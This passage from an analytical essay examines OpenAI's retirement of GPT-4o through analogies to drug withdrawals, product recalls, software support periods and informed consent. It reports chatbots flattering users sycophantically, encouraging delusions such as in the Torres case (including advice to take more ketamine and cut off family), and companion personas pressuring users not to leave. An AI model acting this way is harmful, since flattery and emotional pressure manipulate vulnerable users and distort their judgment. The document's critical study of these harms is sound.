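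Congress later granted part of what the group wanted. Under the Right to Try Act of 2018, people with a life-threatening illness who have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial may request an experimental drug without the FDA's permission. The company may refuse, and patients can't sue it for refusing. Drugs the maker has stopped developing or producing don't qualify.

None of these rules covers chatbots. But if dying patients cannot force a company to supply a drug, people who want GPT-4o are unlikely to win such a right by analogy. Whether OpenAI should have done more than the law requires is a separate question. GlaxoSmithKline brought alosetron back even though it had no legal duty to.

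### Testing GPT-4o against the drug cases

Bringing back alosetron and natalizumab was defensible mainly because the patients had a serious condition and no adequate alternative, doctors prescribed the drugs, and the results were monitored. Knowing which patients were at risk would also have helped, but neither drug's maker knew this at first.

| Condition | Alosetron on its return in 2002 | Natalizumab on its return in 2006 | Cisapride on its withdrawal in 2000 |
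|---|---|---|---|
| Serious condition | Yes, under the narrower rules | Yes | Only for some patients |
| No adequate alternative | Yes, for patients whom other treatments had failed | Yes, for patients whom other treatments had failed | Only for a small minority |
| Identifiable risk group | No | No, but monitoring later found one | Yes, but doctors still prescribed it to them |
| Monitoring | Weak | Strict | Strict only in the research programme |
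| Prescriber | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of GPT-4o's users had needs as serious as these patients'. Brandon Estrella says it talked him out of suicide. But no controlled trial has shown that GPT-4o treats any condition, and testimonials can't show that it does. Wolfe cited a review of 27 trials for irritable bowel syndrome in which typically 47% of patients improved on a placebo. Many of them would presumably have credited the placebo for their improvement. Some people who credit GPT-4o with their recovery might likewise have recovered with another attentive chatbot, or with none.

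Mimi and many others say that the newer models are not an adequate alternative. The drug programmes required a patient to have already tried other treatments, rather than accepting her prediction that they would be inadequate. A developer could likewise ask people to spend a month with the successor before applying for the old model. It would also have to reassess from time to time whether the alternatives are adequate. According to Glenn and colleagues, a newer drug, ocrelizumab, now works about as well as natalizumab with a far lower risk of PML, so the case for natalizumab is weaker than it was in 2006.

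OpenAI probably knows more about who is at risk from GPT-4o than the FDA knew about alosetron in 2002. Minors, people with signs of psychosis and people thinking of suicide clearly need protection. But cisapride's maker also knew which patients were at risk. A list of people who shouldn't use GPT-4o would do little for a man who doesn't realise he is deluded, especially since he doesn't need a doctor's approval to use the model.

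OpenAI could in principle monitor users better than Biogen Idec monitored patients, since its computers process every message. It could copy TOUCH by asking users a few questions each month and pausing access when the answers were worrying. However, a brain scan can sometimes reveal PML before the patient has symptoms, and no comparable test exists for a delusion that is just beginning. Many people would also hate a company searching their most private conversations for signs of illness. And monitoring is useful to users only if they learn the results. The FDA repeatedly updated natalizumab's label as it learned more about the drug's risks, whereas OpenAI has published no comparable figures for GPT-4o.

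GPT-4o has no prescriber. A doctor knows something of a patient's history, can refuse a drug the patient wants, and doesn't receive the revenue from its sale. A therapist could perhaps do the same for a chatbot, but few would want responsibility for a product that no trial has tested. Doctors are not a perfect safeguard either. Wolfe found that patients, not doctors, had reported four of the first eight cases of colitis after alosetron returned to the market.

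These comparisons support a small programme for people who already depended on GPT-4o for something serious and had found its successors inadequate, but not the open access that OpenAI sold from August 2025.

### Where the comparison fails

Drug companies have to test a medicine on people before they sell it. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before launch, but is not known to have run a trial of how months of conversation would affect users. Trials miss rare harms, and nobody saw a case of PML in natalizumab's trials before the drug was approved. The great advantage of trials is that they have a comparison group. In one alosetron trial that Wolfe cited, 10 of 1,819 women taking the drug developed ischaemic colitis, against none of 899 receiving traditional treatment. PML is also so rare that two cases were enough to make Biogen Idec suspect its drug. Suicidal thoughts and delusions are common enough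 among people who don't use chatbots that a few cases among GPT-4o users cannot implicate the model in the same way.

The FDA was also independent of the companies. It published the number of injuries, held public hearings, and planned to include a patient with irritable bowel syndrome on the committee that considered alosetron's return. No outside body did this for GPT-4o. OpenAI collected the evidence, judged it and made the decision. Moynihan raised the suspicion that the FDA had been too close to the industry over alosetron, but patients could still see much of the evidence and argue about it in public.

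The products differ even more. Patients vary in how they respond to alosetron, but the tablets are the same for everyone, and the maker can't remove the risk of colitis. GPT-4o's replies depend on what the user types and on the rest of the conversation. A novelist and a man who thinks his mother is spying on him are in effect using different products, so an average rate of harm would be a poor guide to the risk for either of them. Unlike a drug company, OpenAI can also change how the model handles delusions and leave the novelist's conversations mostly alone. But each such change makes the model a little different from the one people asked to keep.

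## What recalled goods and old software versions show

Patients on alosetron needed a new supply every month, so they lost the drug when its maker stopped selling it. But people who bought a heater already have it at home when the company recalls it, and someone with an old version of a program usually has a working copy too. Both comparisons seem more favorable to GPT-4o's users than the drug cases, because the owner can usually decide whether to keep using the product.

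### What a recall requires

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees thousands of products, from toys to off-road vehicles. It acts against "substantial product hazards", which the law defines as defects or breaches of safety rules that create a substantial risk of injury to the public. A company with good reason to suspect such a defect must tell the commission immediately. Most recalls are voluntary, meaning the company agrees to a plan without being ordered to. In the 2019 fiscal year, 259 voluntary recalls covered about 20 million items, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies.

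In CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018), commission officials explain the usual steps in a recall. Shops block sales of the product at the till and on their websites and set aside their stock. The company offers buyers a full refund, a free repair or a free comparable replacement. For some products, CPSC lists other remedies, such as throwing the item away or following new safety instructions. Once the recall is public, nobody may sell the product, even second-hand.

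These duties apply to companies and sellers. An owner who reads the notice can legally keep using the product, and nobody comes to collect it.

A recall notice has to be frank. Patty Davis, then the commission's acting head of communications, told the workshop that it should name the company, the product, the hazard, the remedy and a contact. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement named the product, the date and the replacement, but did not mention a hazard. If OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because it thought the model unsafe, it told its customers less than the commission expects from the maker of a faulty product.

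### How many owners respond

At the same workshop, Carol Cave of the commission's compliance office presented results from 865 closed cases. The correction rate is the share of recalled items that the company has refunded, replaced or repaired.

| Recalled items | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| All items, including unsold stock | 65% |
| Items already with consumers | 6% |
| With consumers, recall announced by press release | 6% |
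| With consumers, company contacted nearly every buyer directly | 50% |
| With consumers, price under $20 | 4% |
| With consumers, price of $10,000 or more | 32% |

The overall rate is high because shops and warehouses are good at returning unsold stock. Among consumers, the largest difference in the table is between hearing about a recall in the news and getting a letter, email or call. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) therefore made direct notice one of the commission staff's two priorities.

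Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) estimates that people return or discard 6% to 10% of recalled products. WHIO reported that owners had returned, repaired or destroyed 22% of the children's products recalled in 2022. That figure comes from the charity Kids In Danger, which reported in *New KID Report and Consumer Survey Reveal Need for Improvements* that only 36% of the companies' progress reports were complete enough to analyse.

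Some owners never hear of the recall, some don't care, and others expect a refund to be more trouble than it is worth. The figures therefore don't show that more than nine owners in ten consider the risk and accept it. Cave said the commission doesn't know how many people understood the risk and chose to live with it.

The correction rate also leaves out people who deal with the hazard themselves. Charles Samuels, a lawyer at the workshop, complained that the commission had been using the wrong measure since the 1970s and should count only products still in use. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 cheap toys, but 700 were thrown away years ago. Owners of the other 300 return 60 and throw away 120. The official rate is 6%, although the recall has removed 60% of the toys that could still hurt a child. These numbers are invented, but CPSC's *Staff Report to Congress CPSIA Section 104(e)* found that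 about 25% of the consumers thought to be using certain recalled infant products had contacted the company, well above 6%.

Unlike the owners in these figures, GPT-4o's subscribers had to act to keep what they were using. Someone who ignores a toy recall keeps the toy, but a ChatGPT user who did nothing when GPT-5 arrived was switched to it, and had to pay and open a submenu to go back. So the people still using GPT-4o in January 2026 had at least chosen it deliberately, which can't be said of most people who still have a recalled toy. OpenAI could also warn its customers more easily than most manufacturers can, because it can show a message to every subscriber who selects a particular model, while a toymaker rarely knows who bought its toys.

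Another finding from the workshop was that consumers responded better when a company let them choose among remedies. Many asked for repairs, which Cave thought might mean they wanted to keep what they had bought. Officials insisted that a replacement have features equivalent to the original, since people who dislike the substitute will keep the dangerous item. OpenAI offered GPT-4o users one remedy, a successor with adjustable warmth, which was not equivalent for people like Mimi.

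### Samsung's Galaxy Note 7

Manufacturers sometimes take the decision away from owners. Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 smartphone in August 2016. Some of the batteries overheated and caught fire. Samsung recalled the phones and sent out replacements, but some of those caught fire too, one of them on a passenger plane at the gate. In October the company stopped making the phone and extended the US recall to all 1.9 million it had sold there. It had received 96 US reports of overheating, including 13 burns and 47 cases of property damage. That was about one report for every 20,000 phones. The US government banned the phone from all flights.

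Some owners of Samsung's recalled Galaxy Note 7 liked the phone and kept it. Samsung first sent them an update that limited charging to 60%. By early December 2016, owners had returned 93% of the US phones, leaving about 130,000. Samsung then announced an update that would prevent the rest from charging at all.

Verizon, a large US mobile network, refused to distribute the update until January. It said that a customer with no other phone might be unable to reach family or an ambulance over the holidays.

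Samsung's decision to disable phones that people had paid for is easy to defend, even though it was more intrusive than ceasing to provide a service. A burning phone can injure the passenger in the next seat or a family asleep upstairs, and the owner can't accept that risk on their behalf. Owners could get a full refund or a different phone that did nearly everything the Note 7 did. Samsung had also said publicly what was wrong and tried milder measures first.

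OpenAI meets only some of these conditions. It had tried milder measures, including routing, and it took away nothing that users owned. But the risk from GPT-4o falls mostly on the person using it, despite the killing in Connecticut, and OpenAI didn't state the hazard when it retired the model. Note 7 owners also didn't have to give up a companion they had talked to every night for a year, as some GPT-4o users did. The Note 7 recall therefore supports overriding users when bystanders are in real danger, but it gives much weaker support to the argument that OpenAI had to protect adults attached to the model from themselves.

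In the GPT-4o dispute, Anina Lampret, the former family therapist, feared that some users would be in danger without the model, much as Verizon feared for customers without a phone. Verizon's concern was a good reason to wait a few weeks and make sure people had a substitute, but not to leave the phones working indefinitely.

### Pinned versions and paid support

Programmers may stay on an old version of a component because a new release can behave differently and break what they have built. To prevent this, they use version pinning, which means setting a program to use one exact version of the component until they decide to switch.

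OpenAI's API lets programmers stay on a particular version of a model by using a dated snapshot. They can instead use an alias, a name that OpenAI redirects to newer models as they appear. On 24 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the alias "chat-latest" to a new snapshot. It recommends using the GPT-6.2 models for finished products and the alias for trying out improvements.

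With ordinary software, the pinned copy is on the programmer's own computer and can run for as long as that computer works. A pinned snapshot runs on OpenAI's computers, so customers can use it only until OpenAI shuts it down. Any version of the snapshot a customer has fine-tuned (trained further on its own data) stops working the same day.

ChatGPT subscribers could not pin a version of a model. "GPT-4o" in the menu meant whichever version OpenAI was running that week. According to Wu, the company said in March 2025 that it planned to turn the improved version then in ChatGPT into a dated snapshot, but it had not done so by August 2026. As a result, even programmers could not pin the version that many of Keep4o's supporters want back.

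Microsoft planned the end of Windows 10 well. It released the operating system in 2015 and said then that support would end in October 2025. After that date, people's computers kept working but stopped receiving free fixes for newly discovered security flaws. Home users could get another year of fixes for $30, or for free if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account. Businesses could buy up to three years of fixes. The first year was $61 per computer and the price doubled each year, for a total of $427 per computer over three years.

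The fee for staying on an old version of Windows pays for Microsoft's work to reduce the risk, and the rising price gives businesses a reason to leave. GPT-4o subscribers paid $20 a month for access, but OpenAI did not commit to making the model safer in return. Under a similar arrangement for GPT-4o, OpenAI would charge for the monitoring and safeguards that an older model needs. A rising price would be harder to justify for GPT-4o, because a business can compare the price with the cost of new computers, while someone who considers the model a partner may pay whatever OpenAI asks.

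Old software can also endanger other people, since criminals use insecure computers to attack others. In May 2017, as the WannaCry ransomware spread, Microsoft released a free fix for Windows XP, three years after it had stopped supporting it. So a maker may decide to protect people who stay on an old version even when they no longer pay or have a contract.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

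Both companies publish minimum notice periods for models in the API.

| Developer | Type of model | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Preview models | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released models | 60 days |

OpenAI may retire models faster if "safety or compliance concerns" require it. In August 2026, it also promised on its *Deprecations* page to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases. The November version omits that promise.

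OpenAI also says that "in some cases" a customer may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, meaning computers set aside for that customer. This is OpenAI's closest equivalent to Microsoft's paid updates. Customers have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI doesn't publish a price or its grounds for refusing.

Anthropic's 60 days' notice is a minimum, and the company tends to stay close to it. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, exactly 60 days later. But Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page also gives the earliest possible retirement date for every model still in full service. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, will stay until at least 9 November 2027, a year after its release. Customers can plan around that date before they come to depend on the model, as Windows users could.

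According to the same page, Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, which hurts users who value a particular model and researchers who need it for comparison. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Amazon's Bedrock service and the version of Claude that Google manages have their own retirement schedules, so one supplier may still offer a model after another has retired it.

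None of these periods applied to people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT, because OpenAI's terms cover only the API.

### GPT-4o left ChatGPT first

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages, on very different notice:

| What OpenAI shut down | Notice given | Shutdown | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, the API alias for ChatGPT's version | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
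| The first API snapshot, from May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| The API snapshots from August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

The October shutdown went ahead as planned (Batista, *Fim de uma era*, 2026). On 4 December, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the January date.

The last group got about half the notice OpenAI promises for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed this out and noted that OpenAI gave no reason. It also warned that the recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, reasons before it answers by default, which can slow down or break older plug-ins. A programmer on the OpenAI community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". Another asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a genuine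 behavioral replacement". Keep4o's supporters make much the same complaint about GPT-4o.

Some programmers will have had GPT-4o for eleven months longer than subscribers did. A toymaker that recalled a doll as dangerous could not keep selling it to nurseries for another eleven months.

One reading is that OpenAI thought subscribers were in more danger than the people reached through the API. Much API work involves no personal conversation. The choice of versions also fits this reading, because OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest and kept only snapshots from 2024, which predate the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users.

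But OpenAI had announced the end of chatgpt-4o-latest in November, when it was still telling subscribers that it had no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that the company regarded the model as a legacy system with fairly low use. Programmers also paid twice as much to send text to GPT-4o as to GPT-5.1, $2.50 against $1.25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). A determined subscriber could still rebuild a companion on one of the 2024 snapshots, where ChatGPT's router did not apply. If OpenAI had been worried mainly about lonely people talking to GPT-4o, it would probably have tried to prevent that.

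The other reading is that safety did not decide the matter. The best evidence is GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own safety tests. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, 13 February 2026, and will remove it from the API on 11 December, almost five weeks before the last GPT-4o snapshots. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026 but kept it in the API. Similarly, Willison noted in August 2025 that OpenAI had taken GPT-4o out of ChatGPT but had announced no plans to remove it from the API. OpenAI evidently removes models from its consumer app before its API, whatever it thinks of their risks.

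If every model leaves ChatGPT first, the order in which OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o doesn't show that it thought subscribers were at special risk or that it was unconcerned about them, because the order would have been the same in either case.

OpenAI could have used its safety exception to shorten the notice for the May 2024 snapshot, but it gave the full six months. The reasons it offered were better reliability and a simpler choice for developers. The shorter notice in October is unlikely to reflect a danger peculiar to GPT-4o, because the same announcement covered GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

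OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have believed that GPT-4o was too dangerous for anyone to use. That fits the Journal's report that the harms were only part of the reason for retiring it. OpenAI would have removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT before long anyway, and the safety concerns probably made it less willing to keep making an exception for the model.

### A product that nobody owns

Recall law leaves owners alone, which is its most attractive feature for GPT-4o's users, but that feature doesn't carry over to them. The owner of a recalled toaster can keep using it without the manufacturer's help, whereas GPT-4o's subscribers had no copy of their own. OpenAI is therefore subject to the rule for sellers, which requires a company to stop supplying a product it concludes is a serious hazard. When the product is a hosted model, stopping the supply also stops people from using it.

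However, recall law requires a seller to stop selling a product only if it poses a substantial risk of injury, and the company has to tell the commission and the public what that risk is. If OpenAI cites the seller's duty to stop as grounds for withdrawing a model, it also has to accept the seller's duty to explain the risk.

Paid support for old software is a better comparison for a model that is only somewhat riskier than its replacement. In both cases the maker has to keep working for people who won't switch, and can reasonably charge them and set an end date. But a hosted model stops completely on that date, while a computer with unsupported software keeps working. GPT-4o's subscribers therefore needed more warning than Windows 10's users, but they got 15 days compared with the ten years Microsoft gave.

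OpenAI could narrow that gap without keeping any model forever. If it had applied its ordinary API terms to ChatGPT, subscribers told on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o was being retired would have kept it until late July. The company was running other versions of the model for programmers throughout that period. It could still have retired the model sooner under the safety exception, but then it should have told subscribers that safety was the reason.

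## What warnings and consent can do

If OpenAI thought GPT-4o was riskier than its successors, it could have said so in January 2026 and let subscribers who accepted the risk keep the model for longer. A company wrongs people less when they knowingly accept a risk, but only if their acceptance is genuine. Medical ethics has the most developed test of genuine acceptance. A patient's informed consent is valid if the doctor discloses the risks and the patient understands them, decides voluntarily, is competent to decide, and remains free to withdraw.

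### Whether a chatbot user can give informed consent

Disclosing risks is harder for a chatbot developer than for a surgeon, who can usually say how many patients in a thousand get an infection. OpenAI may not know how many GPT-4o users in a thousand are harmed, and its published tests don't give a figure.

People can consent to a risk even when its size is unknown. Volunteers in the first trial of a new drug accept a risk that nobody can quantify, and their consent is valid as long as the researchers tell them that. A developer could likewise tell users that it has seen signs of serious harm but doesn't know the rate, and explain why it still thinks the older model is worse. But it shouldn't stay ignorant on purpose. If it avoids measuring the rate because the result might be embarrassing, it is withholding information from the people whose consent it wants.

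Users also have to understand what the developer tells them, and many already have wrong ideas about chatbots. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) cites research in which many users believed that laws such as HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, protected their chats. Most chatbot platforms fall outside those laws. Sycophancy is harder to grasp because users have to recognise it in replies about their own work or lives. In a 24-person experiment by Bo and colleagues (2025), most participants did not notice that a chatbot was excessively sycophantic.

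Attachment alone doesn't make a choice involuntary, but the way a company asks for consent can pressure a user who is attached to a model. Someone who must tick a box tonight to keep a companion she has talked to for a year will probably tick it, whatever she is agreeing to. OpenAI could reduce that pressure by asking her weeks before any deadline.

Most adults would pass a reasonable competence test when they signed up. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A developer that turned away everyone with a psychiatric history would still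 have accepted him.

Users can withdraw consent by closing the app or canceling a subscription, but some companions make leaving harder. *Digital Companionship* (2025) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who wanted to keep the "right to turn Replika off", and describes even deeply invested users as aware that they could end the relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), however, users described companions that frequently expressed needs of their own, which made the users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. A persona built on a general model such as GPT-4o could presumably do the same.

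### Warnings on products

Most people accept online terms without reading them, so few will learn of a risk that a developer mentions only there. They are more likely to notice a prominent warning. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption*, reviewed 14 randomised trials of health warnings on food and alcoholic drinks. They pooled nine studies with 12,635 participants and found that people were 26% less likely to choose a product with a warning on it. If 50 people in 100 would normally pick a sugary drink, about 37 would pick it with the label.

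However, all the trials took place online or in a laboratory and measured people's choices immediately after a single exposure. Warnings on real bottles seem to do less. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that compulsory warnings on alcohol were associated with changes in people's intentions but not in their drinking, though it rates the review behind that finding as having a high risk of bias. But Clarke and colleagues cite research showing that warnings on cigarette packets reduce smoking, and that warnings with pictures work better than text alone. So warnings can affect even an addictive habit, although a smoker sees the packet many times a day.

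A warning may also keep people away from something without protecting those who use it anyway. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) gave people advance warnings about false information, with rebuttals. The warnings made people less likely to choose unreliable sources but did not neutralise the misinformation.

### Warnings about flattery

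*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, then had 2,610 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with it over eight turns.

One group saw no label. A second saw a banner throughout the chat saying "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. A third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

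The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two stronger warnings changed people's answers compared with no label. A difference of −0.18 in trust means about 57% of the unwarned participants trusted the chatbot more than the average warned participant did.

| Measure | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
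| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a flattering chatbot but do not reliably reduce its influence on them. They suggest that the flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings didn't affect. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others while doubting that it happens to them.

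The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. People's belief that they were in the right fell almost as much as their view of the chatbot's objectivity, though the experiment could not distinguish that fall from zero. The researchers had decided beforehand to call an effect negligible only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more, but for this measure the data are consistent with an improvement of up to 0.19 or 0.20. A warning may therefore slightly reduce the influence of flattery, but it clearly doesn't remove it.

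Making the warning more prominent may not help much either. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer influenced them. But people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, against 3.40 for the bold version, so the question was a poor measure. Todkar also suggests that disclaimers can increase trust by making an AI seem honest, but that claim rests on a few written comments, and the average ratings don't establish it.

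### Knowing about flattery and still believing it

Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether knowing about sycophancy would protect a perfectly rational user. The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she gives an opinion, and the chatbot replies with one of two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. A sycophantic chatbot picks or invents whatever best supports the opinion she just gave. She then revises her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

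A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds on a belief by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) each time a reply supports it. If she starts at even odds, twelve more replies for the belief than against it bring her to about 130 to 1. That is above 99% confidence, which the researchers count as a catastrophic delusion if the belief is false.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the trusting users became deluded. Users who knew the chatbot might be flattering them, and tried to work out how often, became deluded much less often. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, they still became deluded significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher levels the flattery was easier to spot. Restricting the chatbot to true facts didn't solve the problem, because it could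 still choose which facts to mention.

The simulated user hears only from the chatbot. Real people can ask a friend or stop talking to it, so the simulation can't estimate how many of them would become deluded. But it does show that a user who knows about sycophancy and reasons well can still be misled. This seems to have happened outside the simulation too. Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral.

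### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Lawmakers in New York and California have required chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argue against relying on these reminders in an opinion paper, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human. Some confide in a chatbot for that reason, because it won't judge them, and doing so can deepen their attachment.

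Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), who had been discussing the possible loss of her boyfriend, said she felt sad to be talking to an AI because she had nobody else to turn to. They fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could encourage thoughts of suicide in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. They cite a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

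These are reasons for caution rather than experimental evidence of harm. The participant's sadness came from her own awareness of her situation, and the young person's message doesn't show that a reminder contributed to the death. The evidence that reminders do little good is stronger. The plain AI label had no detectable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, and Cheng and colleagues found that knowing a reply came from an AI did not protect people from its flattery. In any case, GPT-4o's users needed to know how safe OpenAI thought the model was, which a reminder that it was an AI would not tell them.

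### What a signature does in law

A company may also ask customers to sign a waiver, giving up the right to sue over certain injuries. In 1956 Hugo Tunkl entered a research hospital run by the University of California. To be admitted, he had to sign a form releasing the university from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them carefully. He was in great pain, under sedation and probably unable to read. He later sued over injuries he blamed on two doctors' negligence, and his widow continued the case after he died. A jury decided that he knew or should have known what the form meant, and the trial court ruled for the university.

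Tobriner (1963), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California*, accepted the jury's finding but still held the waiver invalid. California law forbids contracts that excuse people from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. Courts had disagreed about how far this rule covered negligence, but had consistently refused to enforce waivers that affected the public interest.

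Tobriner listed the typical features of such waivers, though a contract needs only some of them to qualify. The business is suitable for public regulation and offers the public an important service, often one that some people can't do without. It has much more bargaining power than its customers, and its standard contract gives them no option to pay extra for protection against negligence. It also has control over the customer or the customer's property.

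A waiver for GPT-4o would have some of these features. ChatGPT is open to almost anyone on terms that an ordinary subscriber can't negotiate, and states have begun to regulate chatbots. But subscribers don't need GPT-4o the way a sick patient needs a hospital, because they can select a newer model from the same menu. Nor are they under OpenAI's control the way a sedated patient is under a surgeon's. A court could plausibly either enforce the waiver against claims of ordinary negligence or refuse to. If OpenAI fraudulently hid what it knew about the model to get users to sign, the waiver would not protect it from liability for that fraud. And no user could sign away the claims of someone like Suzanne Adams, who never used ChatGPT.

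OpenAI's terms already try to shift some responsibility to users. Since October 2025 they have forbidden use of its services for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who works on AI, said of the wording, "who knows if this is going to be sufficient". OpenAI's legal responsibility for deaths linked to ChatGPT was still unsettled at the start of December 2026.

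A company can have moral permission to supply something risky without having legal immunity, and the reverse is also possible. The jury held Tunkl to a form he probably couldn't read, which was hardly informed consent. A well-informed GPT-4o user might freely accept the model's risks, making it morally acceptable for OpenAI to supply it, but a court might still let her sue if the company was careless. She would have accepted only the risks that remain when OpenAI takes reasonable care, not those it creates by neglecting its safeguards. OpenAI could therefore ask for consent without asking for a waiver, which would give users more reason to believe its account of the risks.

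### A consent procedure for GPT-4o

Suppose OpenAI decided to offer GPT-4o for another year to adults who apply. It could begin with a statement like this:

> GPT-4o is an older model, and we think it is less safe than our current ones. It is more likely to agree with you when you are wrong. In our tests, it gave about twice as many poor replies as a newer model when people talked about suicide or self-harm. Some people have developed false beliefs or come to serious harm after long conversations with it, and you may not notice if this happens to you. We do not know how often it happens, or how often the model was the cause.

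The rest of the procedure could work as follows:

1. **Comprehension check.** The applicant explains in her own words what she would do if GPT-4o agreed that her sister was plotting against her. OpenAI also teaches her to ask questions instead of stating opinions, since Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, in *Ask don't tell*, found that the way a user frames a message affects how sycophantic the reply is.
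2. **Delay.** She waits a week and then confirms that she still wants the model. She can use the newer models in the meantime.
3. **Named contact.** She names a friend, relative or clinician who agrees to the role, and she decides what OpenAI may tell that person.
4. **Renewal.** OpenAI asks for her consent again after two weeks, after two months and then every three months. Each time it shows her how many hours she has used the model and anything new it has learned about the risks.
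5. **Exit.** She can leave at any time and take her conversations with her. OpenAI tests that GPT-4o doesn't plead with users to stay.

| Step | Whom it could protect | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk statement | Someone who would leave if she knew OpenAI's judgment | Someone who thinks the risk applies only to other people |
| Comprehension check | Someone who clicks through without reading | Someone who can explain flattery but believes it anyway |
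| Delay | Someone who applies on impulse or in a brief crisis | Someone who has depended on the model for months |
| Named contact | Someone whose friends would notice a change | Someone with nobody to name |
| Renewal | Someone who now uses the model more than she wants to | Someone who becomes ill between renewals |
| Exit | Someone who wants to stop but feels guilty | Someone who doesn't want to stop |

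The experiments on warnings mostly tested labels that people could ignore, so they are weak evidence about a procedure that makes people stop and answer questions. Applicants would also get used to the procedure, and by the fourth renewal many would probably know which answers would let them keep using the model.

OpenAI could make the renewals more useful by asking users about their behaviour. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment partly by whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acted on its advice. A user whose scores on such questions rise sharply could see the change and decide for herself what to do. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers, found that some users judge themselves for depending on a companion, so OpenAI should also let people leave without having to explain why.

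The named contact is the most promising step and the easiest to get wrong. *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* describes plans for a chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. Participants with experience of these disorders thought the chatbot should tell users at the start that it would alert other services, such as their doctor, if it found a risk. Psychologists worried about what a chatbot might do after assessing someone's risk. Stein-Erik Soelberg might well have named his mother, and a call to her from OpenAI could have confirmed his belief that she was watching him. Users should therefore be able to name a professional instead, and OpenAI should check at each renewal that the choice still makes sense.

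### The user who becomes ill after consenting

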